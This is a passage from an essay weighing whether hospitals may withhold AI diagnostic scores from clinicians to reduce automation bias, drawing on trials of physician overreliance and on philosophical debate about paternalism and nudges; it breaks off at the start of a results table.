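A one-line warning seems to do little to reduce reliance on AI advice. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, an explanation attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students who also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. Because so few students switched in either group, the warning had little room to reduce switching. The cases were also ambiguous, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake, and the trial is better evidence about reliance in general than about overreliance.

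*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that put training to a harder test. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes for six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They could consult or ignore diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw the suggestions unchanged, and the other half saw suggestions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Three other physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

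Physicians who saw unchanged suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The correct diagnosis was at the top of the list in 90.5% of cases for physicians with unchanged suggestions and 76.1% for those with planted errors. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. Using the tool was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

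*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so a hospital can't use it to judge whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

A separate trial suggests that overreliance may not justify withholding AI advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan with similar training completed up to six cases. Those who used a language model scored 71.4%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The two trials are not strictly comparable, since the cases and graders may have differed. Still, the 73.3% that doctors scored with advice that was wrong half the time is far above the 42.6% scored without AI advice.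 A hospital that hid every suggestion from these doctors to protect them from the wrong ones could easily have done more harm than the errors did.

The Pakistani result means that a doctor who thinks a course has made her immune to overreliance is probably wrong, so a soft paternalist can call her wish to see scores uninformed. But the hospital can inform her by telling her about the trial and sharing her own figures with her. She will then know how strongly the scores influence her, which can make her wish voluntary without making her any better at resisting wrong scores.

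### Good at medicine, good at judging the machine

Doubting whether a licensed specialist can tell when an AI is wrong need not insult her medical competence. Her licence certifies that she can diagnose and treat patients, but recognising an AI's errors is a partly separate skill, which no medical board examined when it licensed her. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Strong teams tended to reject correct advice, weak teams tended to accept wrong advice, and middling teams balanced the two errors best.

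Medical experience reduces overreliance to some degree. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of films rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. The researchers first built up the readers' trust with ten correct suggestions, then gave wrong ones in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a tool in clinical use would.

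The most detailed recent evidence comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, nearly all past residency, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These specialists were therefore much worse at rejecting a wrong answer when it came with a plausible citation. The counts are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the model, so the citations may not have caused the difference.

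Showing more information on the screen does not reliably make people better at judging when to follow an AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of displaying advice that was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. People followed the AI more often with the second display, but they were no better at telling when it was right.

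None of this makes the doctor incompetent in Feinberg's sense. He counts adults as competent if they are above a minimum threshold of ability to run their own lives, and a dermatologist who is misled by a citation is well above it. A gap in her skill can count against her wish to see the AI's advice only if she doesn't know about it. The hospital's software also has to be good at judging when the AI is wrong, and a doctor may fairly ask how good it is.

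### Does the expert want accuracy above everything?

Weak paternalists have a simpler defence, which is that withholding advice can serve the expert's own goals. Doctors want correct diagnoses, and judges want to release the defendants who will come back for trial. If hiding an AI score helps a doctor make more correct diagnoses, the hospital has corrected only her means of reaching her goal, as a seat-belt law does for a driver who wants to be safe.

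The comparison works if accuracy is her only goal, or at least outweighs her others. But she may also want to learn how the tool fails, and a program that hides the scores that would mislead her also hides the examples she could learn from. She may also want to be able to answer for her decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, and one who ignores a right one may be liable for disregarding available information. The review cites advice that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation, which she can't do for a score she never saw.

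Some of an expert's own ends can favour withholding AI advice. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) argues that clinicians who lean on AI may lose the habit of forming their own hypotheses, grow less confident in their judgement, and find it harder to explain or defend their decisions. The evidence comes mostly from outside psychology, and van Zyl presents the paper as a commentary. But a psychologist who shares these worries might be glad if the system hid even its good suggestions to protect their independent judgement.

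The hospital can't infer the doctor's ends from her job title, so it has to ask her. If she says she would trade some accuracy for independence, the hospital can no longer use the weak defence. It may still refuse that trade for the patient's sake, but it can't justify the refusal by appealing to her own ends.

### Judging one doctor by the others

A doctor may object that she is being judged by how other doctors behave, because the reliance model has very little data about her. Reliance varies a great deal between groups. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a sample of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although on average they trusted them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall.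 A model trained on the first group would probably withhold too much advice from the dermatologists.

The effect of AI advice varies even within a single specialty. Of the 46 physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, 37 did better with the AI, eight did the same and one did worse. A rule based on the average would show the AI's answers to all of them, including the one who did worse, but withholding the answers for fear of overreliance would deny them to the 37 who benefited.

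Developers can estimate a doctor's overreliance from her own record, as Wolczynski and colleagues do when they fit their model to practice cases, but only a few of those cases are informative. Suppose she reads 50 old films and the tool is wrong on ten. Her first diagnosis is right on seven of the ten, and she switches to the tool's wrong score on three of those seven. Her measured rate of overreliance is 43%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 82%. To get a more precise estimate, the developers will have to add data from other doctors or give her several hundred films to read.

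Medical guidelines routinely apply group data to individuals, for example by setting an age for cancer screening. The soft paternalist, however, must show that this particular expert is uninformed or not thinking clearly. Knowing that people like her often rely too much on AI gives the hospital a reason to warn and test her, but it does not show that either is true of her. A hospital that withholds the advice for the patients' sake can justify this more easily, because it can defend the rule by its average results, as it does with most safety rules.

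### Agreeing in advance

The doctor could consent to the policy in advance. Suppose she looks at her record in January and signs an agreement that lets the software hide any score predicted to mislead her, even if she later asks to see it. In June she gets a puzzling film and asks for the hidden score. Feinberg's view supports the hospital if it refuses. Arneson explains that on this view people may give up some of their future freedom, so an earlier voluntary choice can bind a later one, much as a debt does. Because the doctor consented, the policy is closer to self-binding than to paternalism.

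Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected to beg for release once he heard the Sirens, and he did. The doctor, however, asks for the score before she has seen it, so the score cannot have clouded her request. Unless she is exhausted or rushed, her wish in June is as clear-headed as her signature in January, and she may know more by then, for instance that the tool has been updated. The hospital can hold her to the agreement only because she made it, as a lender holds a borrower to a loan. A sensible agreement would let her cancel with a few days' notice but not in the middle of a case, which would block impulsive requests and leave her free to change her mind.

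The agreement must also be voluntary. If the doctor loses shifts by refusing to sign, her choice is partly forced, and so less voluntary by Feinberg's standard. The hospital can't rely on her thanking it later either. Arneson points out that a soft antipaternalist like Feinberg judges the choice as it is now, whatever the person later thinks of the interference. Some contractualists would ask instead what the doctor would agree to if she were suitably informed and motivated, but this test is hard to apply to someone who has read the evidence and said no. The doctor who asks for every score has refused, and her colleagues' agreement can't bind her.

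### The case for hard paternalism

Conly denies that an informed refusal settles the matter. If someone is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, she will tell him, and if he doesn't believe her, she will pull his arm away. She thinks many ordinary choices are like this, because people make errors of reasoning that no amount of education cures. She also doubts that anyone can draw the line between informed and uninformed choices. Many motorcyclists who ride without helmets know the risk but don't vividly imagine the injury, so they only "sort of know" it. The doctor who has read her own record and still expects to do better next time may be in the same position. Conly's only test is whether interference gives people more than it takes away, and she counts its psychological burden as a loss.

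Arneson argues that the right to decide for oneself does not always take priority. Any right has trivial instances, as when his right against theft covers a spare shirt button. A seat belt law restricts self-determination far less than a theocracy that prescribes how to live. When the restriction is slight and the person's good at stake is enormous, he thinks it is fanaticism to insist on the right. According to Pope's *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2003), even Feinberg conceded, in the last of his four volumes on the limits of the criminal law, that paternalistic reasons always carry some weight, though rarely enough to decide the matter.

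Hard paternalism would rarely justify withholding the score for the doctor's own good alone. She usually risks embarrassment, a complaint or perhaps a lawsuit by following a wrong score, whereas Conly's argument is about choices that are gravely bad for the person who makes them. Pope defends hard paternalism only under seven conditions, including strong evidence, a significant harm to the person, and the absence of a less restrictive alternative. The last condition would usually fail, because the hospital could delay the score or put it behind a button instead. The conditions might hold for a doctor on a final warning from her licensing board who follows nearly every wrong score she sees, if delay and warnings have already failed.

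Conly's safeguard against abuse is that nearly everyone shares the weaknesses she has in mind, so a law that guards against them gives no group power over another. A program that singles out one doctor lacks that safeguard.

Both philosophers' arguments are stronger when the patient's good is at stake. If a person's own good can outweigh a slight restriction on her choices, the good of a patient who never accepted the risk can outweigh it more easily.

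## Is withholding advice only a nudge?

A slight restriction is easier to justify than a heavy one, and the hospital may argue that hiding a score hardly restricts the doctor. She can still order any test and enter any diagnosis. On this view, the hospital has only rearranged her screen, much as a canteen manager puts fruit at eye level and cake on a lower shelf. If the comparison holds, withholding AI advice is a nudge, and many people who dislike paternalism accept nudges.

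### What counts as a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a nudge in their book *Nudge* (2008). They call the way a situation presents people's options its "choice architecture". A nudge is any part of that architecture that predictably changes what people do "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive", as Dworkin quotes them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A common example is an employer that enrols everyone in a pension plan but lets them opt out.

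Thaler and Sunstein call their view libertarian paternalism. It is paternalism because a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves", so it may serve only ends they already have. It is libertarian because people can easily choose otherwise. Dworkin considers this a very weak kind of paternalism, since a warning on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody's liberty, and says "benevolence" would describe it just as well. So if the hospital is only nudging the doctor, it is not treating her paternalistically by his definition.

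Whether the five forms of withholding count as nudges depends on which of the doctor's choices the hospital is shaping. Her complaint is about the choice of whether to look at the score. If the relevant choice is instead her diagnosis, all five count as nudges, because she can still enter any diagnosis. By that reading, which is too generous, a bank that left the fees out of its brochure would also be nudging, because every account would still be on sale. The philosopher Hausman points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) that the definition of a nudge, read literally, even covers slipping valium into a rich uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan.

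A delay preserves that choice, because the score appears once she has entered her own diagnosis. A button does too, and is the closest match to the pension plan, because she gets no score by default but can see it with one press. Announced abstention preserves the choice only if the message comes with a way to see the score anyway. Otherwise the hospital has forbidden an option, though openly. Unannounced hiding removes the option and also keeps her from knowing it existed. Shutting her out of the tool altogether is a ban. Sunstein says in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016) that taxes and fines may be justified but are not nudges. The same is true of a ban on looking at scores.

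The hospital can still try to stretch the defence from the button to the hidden score. The argument has three steps.

1. Every screen presents information in some way, so no display is neutral and the hospital has to choose one.
2. Doctors want correct diagnoses, so a display that leads to more of them makes doctors better off by their own standard.
3. A doctor who disagrees can opt out with one click.

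### No screen is neutral

Sunstein italicizes the first step of the argument, "choice architecture is inevitable", in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013) because he thinks critics keep ignoring it. In the exchange that followed Whitman's essay *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, Thaler gives the example of professors at his university, who have a few weeks each year to choose their benefits and sometimes forget. The university can renew last year's choice, cancel their cover or assign a plan at random, but it has to do something. Shane Frederick, also in that exchange, imagines a blank sign beside a river where seventeen people have drowned. Any message the painter writes will affect how many people swim, and so will leaving the sign blank.

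The same is true of the pneumonia score. The hospital can print it in large red figures or small grey ones, and can show it before or after the doctor looks at the X-ray, and any of these choices may change some diagnoses. Removing the tool would not give her a neutral setting either. Fasih (2020), in *Behavioral Psychology in Medicine*, mentions evidence that primary care clinicians working without AI prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections more often towards the end of a clinic day.

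But this does not justify withholding the score, because the hospital must choose when and where to show it and how large to make it, but need not make it unavailable. Whitman, an economist who developed his criticism with Mario Rizzo, objects that "paternalism is inevitable" is itself framing. Even where an institution has to set a default, he says, it could follow customary expectations instead of its own view of what is best for people. In a hospital, the custom is that the doctor responsible for a patient sees the patient's results.

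Sunstein also concedes that institutions can often do without a default and ask people what they want, which he calls active choosing. A hospital could ask each doctor whether she wants to see every score, only the scores she requests, or scores filtered by software. He warns that active choosing can be a burden in technical matters, and a doctor who has never used the tool could hardly give a useful answer on her first day. She could give one after a few months, though, and answering a single question is a small burden.

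### Better off by whose standard?

Sunstein's model of a good nudge is a GPS, which helps drivers reach a destination they have chosen and does not penalize those who ignore it. The hospital would say that the doctor's destination is the right diagnosis. But even if accuracy is all she wants, she still says she is better off seeing every score. To overrule her by her own standard, the hospital has to appeal to what she would say if she reasoned without error.

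Economists call this preference purification, and Hausman criticises it. His friend Mary, a borderline diabetic, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday evening and regrets it on Wednesday morning. To call Tuesday's choice a mistake by Mary's own standards, one has to assume that she has a true ranking of her options that puts refusing the mousse first. But on Tuesday she knew everything relevant and nobody forced her. Behavioural economics itself suggests that people often form their preferences as they choose, so there may be no hidden ranking to recover. An employee might be equally content whether his firm enrols him in a pension plan or leaves him out of it.

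The economist Robert Sugden, whose criticism Hausman draws on, objected that if "as judged by themselves" refers to such latent preferences, the policy is plainly paternalistic. Sunstein disagrees. In a passage Hausman quotes, he says that people's own judgements are, under the right conditions, a good though imperfect test of whether a nudge has improved their welfare. Hausman accepts this but thinks it gives up the original claim, because a person's approval is then only evidence that she is better off. He would justify nudges by rules of thumb, such as that fruit is healthier than mousse and that health is good for most people. He calls such generalisations "a questionable basis for coercive policies" but thinks they are good enough for moving the fruit, because anyone who wants the cake can still take it.

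Part of Hausman's objection doesn't apply to a doctor who gives up a correct reading for a wrong score. Unlike Mary, she resembles Gertrude in *Hamlet*, his other example, who drinks the wine without knowing that it is poisoned. The doctor wanted the right diagnosis and a later test shows that she missed it, so we can call that a mistake without appealing to a purified self. But she might want to see every score only because she started with every score, and might be happy with filtered scores if she had started with them. Neither wish would reveal a true preference. The hospital then has only a rule of thumb that doctors with records like hers make fewer errors when certain scores are missing. By Hausman's reasoning, that justifies putting the score behind a button but is a poor basis for refusing to show it.

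### One click

Sunstein acknowledges in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* that many people will not bother to reverse even a bad default, so easy reversibility can look like mere rhetoric. He still thinks easy reversibility is valuable, because a number of people do opt out when a default is bad enough for them. *“Nudge” in the clinical consultation* distinguishes "nominal" from "effective" freedom of choice, since few people leave schemes that they could leave at any time.

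Clinicians stick with defaults too. Harrison and Patel (2020), in *Designing Nudges for Success in Health Care*, describe a health system that made generic drugs the default in its prescribing software. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from 75.3% to 98.4%, although doctors could still choose the brand-name drug. We can't tell from these figures how many of those doctors agreed with the change and how many didn't notice it.

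Inertia has little effect on a doctor who has already asked the hospital for every score, but the effort needed to see the scores still matters. Changing a setting once takes almost no effort, while pressing a button for each of sixty films is a daily nuisance, and having to record her reasons is a greater burden. Harrison and Patel report a comparison of two ways to steer cancer specialists from a drug costing about $26,000 a year to one costing $215. Endorsement by senior colleagues, with regular feedback on performance, raised the probability of prescribing the cheaper drug by 26% compared with usual care. Where doctors also had to justify the expensive drug to the pharmacy, it rose by 44.9%. Requiring a justification works partly because it is unpleasant, so a hospital that demanded a written reason for each score would be moving away from a nudge.

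If opting out is as easy as defenders of the policy say, a doctor who objects will opt out and see all the advice. Whether or not the extra step improves her accuracy, the hospital no longer decides what she sees. Calling the policy a nudge therefore answers her objection only to the extent that the policy gives her the advice she asked to see.

### Control over one's own judgement

Hausman and Brynn Welch had raised a different objection in a 2010 essay, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes at length. They agree that nudges barely affect people's freedom, but worry that nudges reduce their autonomy, meaning their control over "their own evaluations and deliberation". A voluntary pension plan gives staff a new option, but if their employer designs it around their inertia, the result reflects her tactics as well as their judgement.

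Hausman and Welch compare a seat-belt law with an imaginary subliminal message, "Brush your teeth!", flashed during television programmes. The driver is unhappy but knows what the law requires and decides to obey it, while the viewer doesn't know that anyone is influencing him. Hausman and Welch find the subliminal message more alarming, although it forbids nothing. Gingerich (2015) quotes their claim that nudges which undermine a person's control over her own deliberation are, on the face of it, as great a threat to liberty in the broad sense as open coercion.

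On this view, openly banning the tool might wrong the doctor less than quietly removing a few scores. Under a ban, she knows her diagnosis rests on the film and the notes. If the software removes scores without telling her, she thinks she has weighed everything the hospital has to offer, so she is mistaken about her own reasoning.

Sunstein replies to such objections that people keep their agency as long as they can choose otherwise, and that they always exercise it within some choice architecture. He also endorses Chris Mills's argument that many nudges promote autonomy if they serve people's own goals, the designers are open about them, and opting out is easy. These are good arguments for the button, but they don't justify hiding advice unannounced, because nobody can opt out of that.

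Hausman and Welch think that an institution may shape choices when it cannot avoid doing so. They also accept measures that counteract a weakness without pushing people towards one option, such as a cooling-off period. A hospital that delays the score does something similar, since the doctor forms her own view and then sees all the advice. The reliance model, however, does push her towards one option. It hides a score only when the tool contradicts her, so it favours the diagnosis she already had.

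### The slope from a button to a ban

Whitman fears that mild nudges lead to harsh ones. He argues that people tend to prefer whatever seems to be the middle option, and that what seems to be the middle changes as each new policy becomes normal. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan that people can freely leave looks moderate today. Once that is normal, automatic contribution increases look moderate, and later so does a plan that no one can leave. People also tolerate small changes, so a policy that can be tightened gradually can become much stricter without meeting resistance. He does not consider this a decisive objection, but he wants policymakers to count the risk against the first step.

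Thaler asked for evidence that mild interventions lead to stricter ones. He argued that the United States repealed Prohibition, and that the smoking bans Whitman cites mostly protect other people from smoke. Frederick added that a successful restriction can reduce the demand for more. For example, if a warning sign prevents drownings, swimmers grow bolder and further rules seem less reasonable. Jonathan Klick, a law professor in the same exchange, replied that Prohibition itself had grown out of a campaign for voluntary pledges.

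Hospital software has the features that worry Whitman. Delaying a score, putting it behind a button, openly withholding it and hiding it without notice lie on a continuum, and one programmer can move the hospital along it. An update that raises the share of hidden scores from 2% to 10% needs no vote, and the doctors may not notice it. Thaler's point that smoking bans went far because other people were at risk does not reassure the doctor either. Here the patient is at risk, so the hospital will always have a respectable reason to go one step further. Thaler's advice to judge each proposal on its merits is still sound if somebody does so. The hospital could publish a ceiling on the share of scores it hides and treat any increase as a new policy that needs its own evidence.

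### Feedback and openness

Farrell and Shalizi, in *Do the Right Thing*, instead doubt that well-meaning experts can use statistics to steer people towards their real interests. A magazine printed their article under a headline that equated nudges with coercion, and Shalizi (2011), in *A Nudge Is as Good as a Wink to a Blind Bat*, protested that coercion was not their complaint. He wrote that nudgers who work by stealth break the feedback that keeps them accountable and shows them whether their policy works. That feedback, for him, includes people's experience of getting what they thought they wanted and finding that it was no good.

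Errors are especially hard to report when a hospital hides scores without notice. A doctor can report a wrong score that she sees, but if the software hides a correct score and she misses a case of pneumonia, she doesn't know there is anything to report. The developers also stop learning how she would respond to the kinds of scores they hide, so their model of her becomes outdated in the cases where they use it to withhold scores.

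Readers who commented on Farrell's post *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) doubted that nudges are special. One pointed out that an elected legislature can pass an automatic pension scheme like any other law, and voters can punish the legislators who passed it. That is a fair answer for policies that an institution adopts in public.

The economist Edward Glaeser raised a similar worry, arguing that everyone can see a tax or a ban, whereas mild paternalism depends on subtle wording and is harder to control. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* sets out the same concern as an objection about power, that citizens can't control the people who use nudges if they can't easily notice the nudges. Sunstein replies that officials should hide nothing and submit nudges to public scrutiny, preferably in advance. A hospital could do this by publishing its rule for hiding scores and showing the doctor the hidden scores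 after each case is closed.

Dworkin shows that nudges can be more or less open. In one experiment, researchers hung a picture of a pair of eyes above an office coffee pot, and people paid more for their coffee. Most of them had not noticed the picture or had not connected it with paying. Diners in a canteen at least see where the fruit is, though they may not know that anyone put it there for their health. Smokers know what the warning on a packet is for. An institution can be even more open by explaining the psychology behind its nudge. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned that somebody had chosen it for its effect, so disclosing a nudge need not make it ineffective.

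Hiding a score can reveal what the tool predicted. If the software hides scores only when the tool disagrees with the doctor, she can infer from a "score hidden" notice that it disagreed, and since the diagnosis is a yes or a no, she knows its prediction. Say that she reads 100 films, the tool disagrees on 20, and the software hides 10 of those 20 scores. To make the notice uninformative, the software would also have to hide 40 of the 80 scores that agree with her. Then 10 of the 50 notices, or 20%, would cover a disagreement, the same rate as over all 100 films. Jabbour and colleagues had their clinicians confirm that a missing score might point either way. Under a reliance model, that statement would be false unless the hospital also hid scores that agreed with the doctor.

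So the hospital can issue notices that reveal the advice, hide a lot of advice needlessly, or drop the notices for single cases and announce only the general rule. The last option would meet Sunstein's minimum requirement that officials tell the public what they are doing, but the doctor would still not know whether advice was being withheld in the case in front of her.

Sunstein also relies on an argument by the American judge Robert Jackson, who wrote that "nothing opens the door to arbitrary action so effectively" as letting officials pick a few people to whom a law applies, because those few cannot make enough political trouble. If a rule hides scores between 40 and 60 from a whole department, thirty doctors will complain at the next meeting, but if a model hides scores from only one doctor, she will complain alone and her complaint will be easy to dismiss as vanity.

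### Nudging someone who acts for others

Most writers on nudges think of savers, smokers and people in canteens, whose choices mainly affect themselves, but hospitals nudge doctors for the sake of patients and budgets. Harrison and Patel arrange the methods on a ladder. Near the bottom are messages, such as an email telling doctors how their prescribing compares with that of their colleagues. Higher up are public commitments. When doctors in five practices posted a letter in the examination room promising to avoid unnecessary antibiotics, inappropriate prescribing fell by 19.7% relative to doctors who posted no letter. At the top are prompts at the moment of decision and defaults. One health system's software identified patients eligible for cardiac rehabilitation and prepared the referral, and the referral rate rose from 15% to 85%, or to 80% in Fasih's account.

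These measures add something to the screen or change what happens when the doctor does nothing. A doctor who accepts the generic still knows that the brand exists. Hiding a score takes information away, so we can infer little about it from the good record of defaults and prompts. The closest case is when hospitals cut back reminders because doctors had too many. An alert about flu vaccination raised the vaccination rate by an adjusted 6.6% when it went to doctors. The rate rose by 9.5% when the alert went to medical assistants, who asked the patients and prepared the order for the doctor to review. This reduced the number of alerts doctors saw without anyone having to judge whether they could be trusted with them.

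Harrison and Patel recommend defaults where clinicians and patients have weak preferences and guidelines clearly support the default. The doctor who demands every score has a strong preference, and no clinical guideline specifies which scores hospitals should hide from her. By this standard, if the evidence is good, the hospital may hide scores by default from colleagues who don't care, but not from her. Harrison and Patel also give a radiation oncology department as an example of how to change a default. Before changing the default for imaging during palliative radiotherapy, its leaders made the project an official goal, met all the faculty, showed them their own performance and told everyone about the new setting. Unnecessary daily imaging fell by 18.6%, and the team then asked the clinicians for criticism.

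Doctors apply similar standards when they nudge others. The physicians interviewed for *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* thought steering patients and families could help in acute situations with a clear clinical course. They were uneasy about steering that was not open, and about steering in grey areas such as palliative care. A doctor could reasonably ask her hospital to apply the same standards when it nudges her.

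Libertarian paternalism fits professionals badly. The hospital hides a score to make the patient better off, but the doctor is the one who can opt out, so "as judged by themselves" could refer to either of them. If it refers to the doctor, she has already given her judgement by asking for the scores. If it refers to the patient, he would presumably judge that a correct diagnosis makes him better off, but nobody has nudged him, because he has never seen the screen and has nothing to opt out of. The phrase is even harder to apply in court, where a defendant and his possible victims may judge the same ruling in opposite ways.

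The split also weakens the usual reason for an easy exit. A saver may leave the pension plan because he will bear the consequences if he is wrong, whereas a doctor's mistake mostly harms the patient. Dworkin notes that a nudge for the good of other people is not paternalistic even on Thaler and Sunstein's definition, and Sunstein accepts that harm to third parties may justify mandates as well as nudges. A hospital that defends its policy as protecting patients therefore gains little by calling it a nudge. If it can satisfy Mill's harm principle, it may have a case for more than a nudge. The doctor can no longer defend keeping an exit on the grounds that she bears the consequences, and must rely on her responsibility for the diagnosis or on information about the patient that the software lacks.

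An institution may also have ends that belong to neither doctor nor patient. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a nudged person can reason well and still be manipulated, because designers can count on her to guide herself towards their ends. A good example would be a hospital that hid scores that contradicted a doctor's reading because each one takes five minutes of paid time. The doctor would reason soundly from the film and finish sooner, but never learn that the hospital had hidden the scores to save time.

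### Distorting influence or missing evidence?

Defenders of hiding scores often say it removes a distorting influence, while critics often say it removes evidence. Both descriptions can be true of a single score, and some arithmetic shows which matters more.

Suppose the doctor has read the film and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%, and that a score of 80 is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, whatever else is on the film. By Bayes' rule, the score doubles the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, so she should now put the chance at 46%. But she sees the 80 and puts the chance at 80%. Her estimate is now 34 points too high, whereas without the score it would have been 16 points too low. The score brings a doctor closer to the correct estimate if she adjusts in the right direction by less than twice the correct amount, which here means ending up below 62%.

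Prescribing antibiotics, however, is a yes-or-no decision. If a missed pneumonia counts as a loss of 2 and needless antibiotics as a loss of 1, as in the first section, she should prescribe when the chance of pneumonia is above one third. At her initial estimate of 30%, she would not prescribe. The score should raise her estimate to 46% but raises it to 80%. Both are above one third, so she makes the right decision despite overreacting. Hiding the score would have left the patient untreated. If she had started at 10%, the score should have raised her estimate only to 18%. A jump to 60% would then make her prescribe antibiotics that the evidence does not support, and hiding the score would prevent that.

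Hiding a score therefore protects the doctor's deliberation when the score would change her mind but the evidence as a whole does not justify the change. The clearest case is an uninformative score, such as one from a range where the tool does no better than chance. Hiding a score impairs her deliberation when the score would rightly have changed her mind, even if she would have given it too much weight. The hospital's software has to use her stated diagnosis and confidence to distinguish these cases, and it will sometimes get them wrong.

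If a score is informative but the doctor overrates it, the better remedy is to correct the weight she gives it. If she misreads a score of 80 as an 80% probability, the hospital can replace it with an actual probability. *Choosing how to decide*, which is about end-of-life care, points out that some nudges bring about good reasoning instead of exploiting bad reasoning, and a plainer number would do that. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI ask people searching questions rather than steer them to an answer. Such a tool might ask the doctor what else could explain the shadow on the film.

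Even in the favourable cases, hiding advice without announcing it misleads the doctor. If she is used to seeing a score whenever it contradicts her diagnosis, she will take a missing score as confirmation. When the software hides a contradicting score, she therefore becomes more confident in her first diagnosis. The hospital meant to protect her from automation bias, but she is now relying on a confirmation the tool never gave.

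## Do clinicians decide better when advice is withheld?

A hospital that hides scores for its patients' sake is predicting that they will get better care. Researchers have often tested this prediction in simulations, but the results have been less encouraging when they observed clinicians using a display that hides some of the scores.

To simulate the effect of withholding advice, researchers record what clinicians decide with and without the AI's advice. They then use the unaided decision wherever their rule would have hidden the advice and the aided decision everywhere else. A benefit calculated this way is simulated, while an observed benefit is one that appears when clinicians use a system that actually withholds some of the advice.

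Simulation is cheap and puts no patient at risk, but it assumes that a doctor who finds a score missing will decide as she would have if the hospital had never bought the tool. If the missing score changes how she thinks about the case, the estimate will be wrong.

### Benefits on paper

An early estimate comes from *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, in which Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to check 200 knee MRI scans for torn ligaments, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Nine sports-medicine specialists gained least (96.5% to 98.2%), and 15 orthopaedic doctors without that training gained most (79.0% to 95.5%).

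The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 aided readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. Wang and colleagues count all 132 as automation bias, which may be slightly too many, because some changes of mind had little to do with the AI's advice. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians went from a wrong answer to the right one while the AI was wrong. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

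The clinicians were still fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. By the paper's counts, when the AI was right and the clinician had been wrong without it, the clinician's answer with AI advice was right about 97% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the clinician gave up the right answer about 24% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then used a statistical model and found that the AI was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one when its output was between about 0.10 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 16 of the 200 scans fell in this range. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on those 16 scans would cut the cases in which it misled a clinician by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, and would lose only 27 of the 833 cases in which it corrected one.

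The effect on patients would be smaller than a reader might expect from the 41.7% figure. Total mistakes would fall from 290 to 265, raising accuracy from 96.4% to about 96.7%. For the nine specialists, with a band fitted to them, mistakes would fall from 33 to 29 in 1,800 readings. Even these gains are probably overestimated, because the researchers calculated them on the same scans they used to draw the band.

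Brown and colleagues simulated both the withholding of advice and the clinicians' responses to it, using records of several hundred thousand emergency department visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. At triage, the AI predicted which patients would need intensive care within a day or would die during the visit. At discharge, it predicted which patients would return within 30 days. The records showed what staff had decided, and a set of rules determined how they would have responded to the AI. The simulated clinicians always accepted its prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or came in with a severe complaint. For everyone else they accepted it one time in five, but they never accepted a prediction that made any patient look less ill than they had thought.

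The table gives the results for a realistic AI, measured as the chance of ranking a patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Brown and colleagues tried three auditor models, which identify predictions to hide, and the last column shows the best of the three.

| Task | Staff alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
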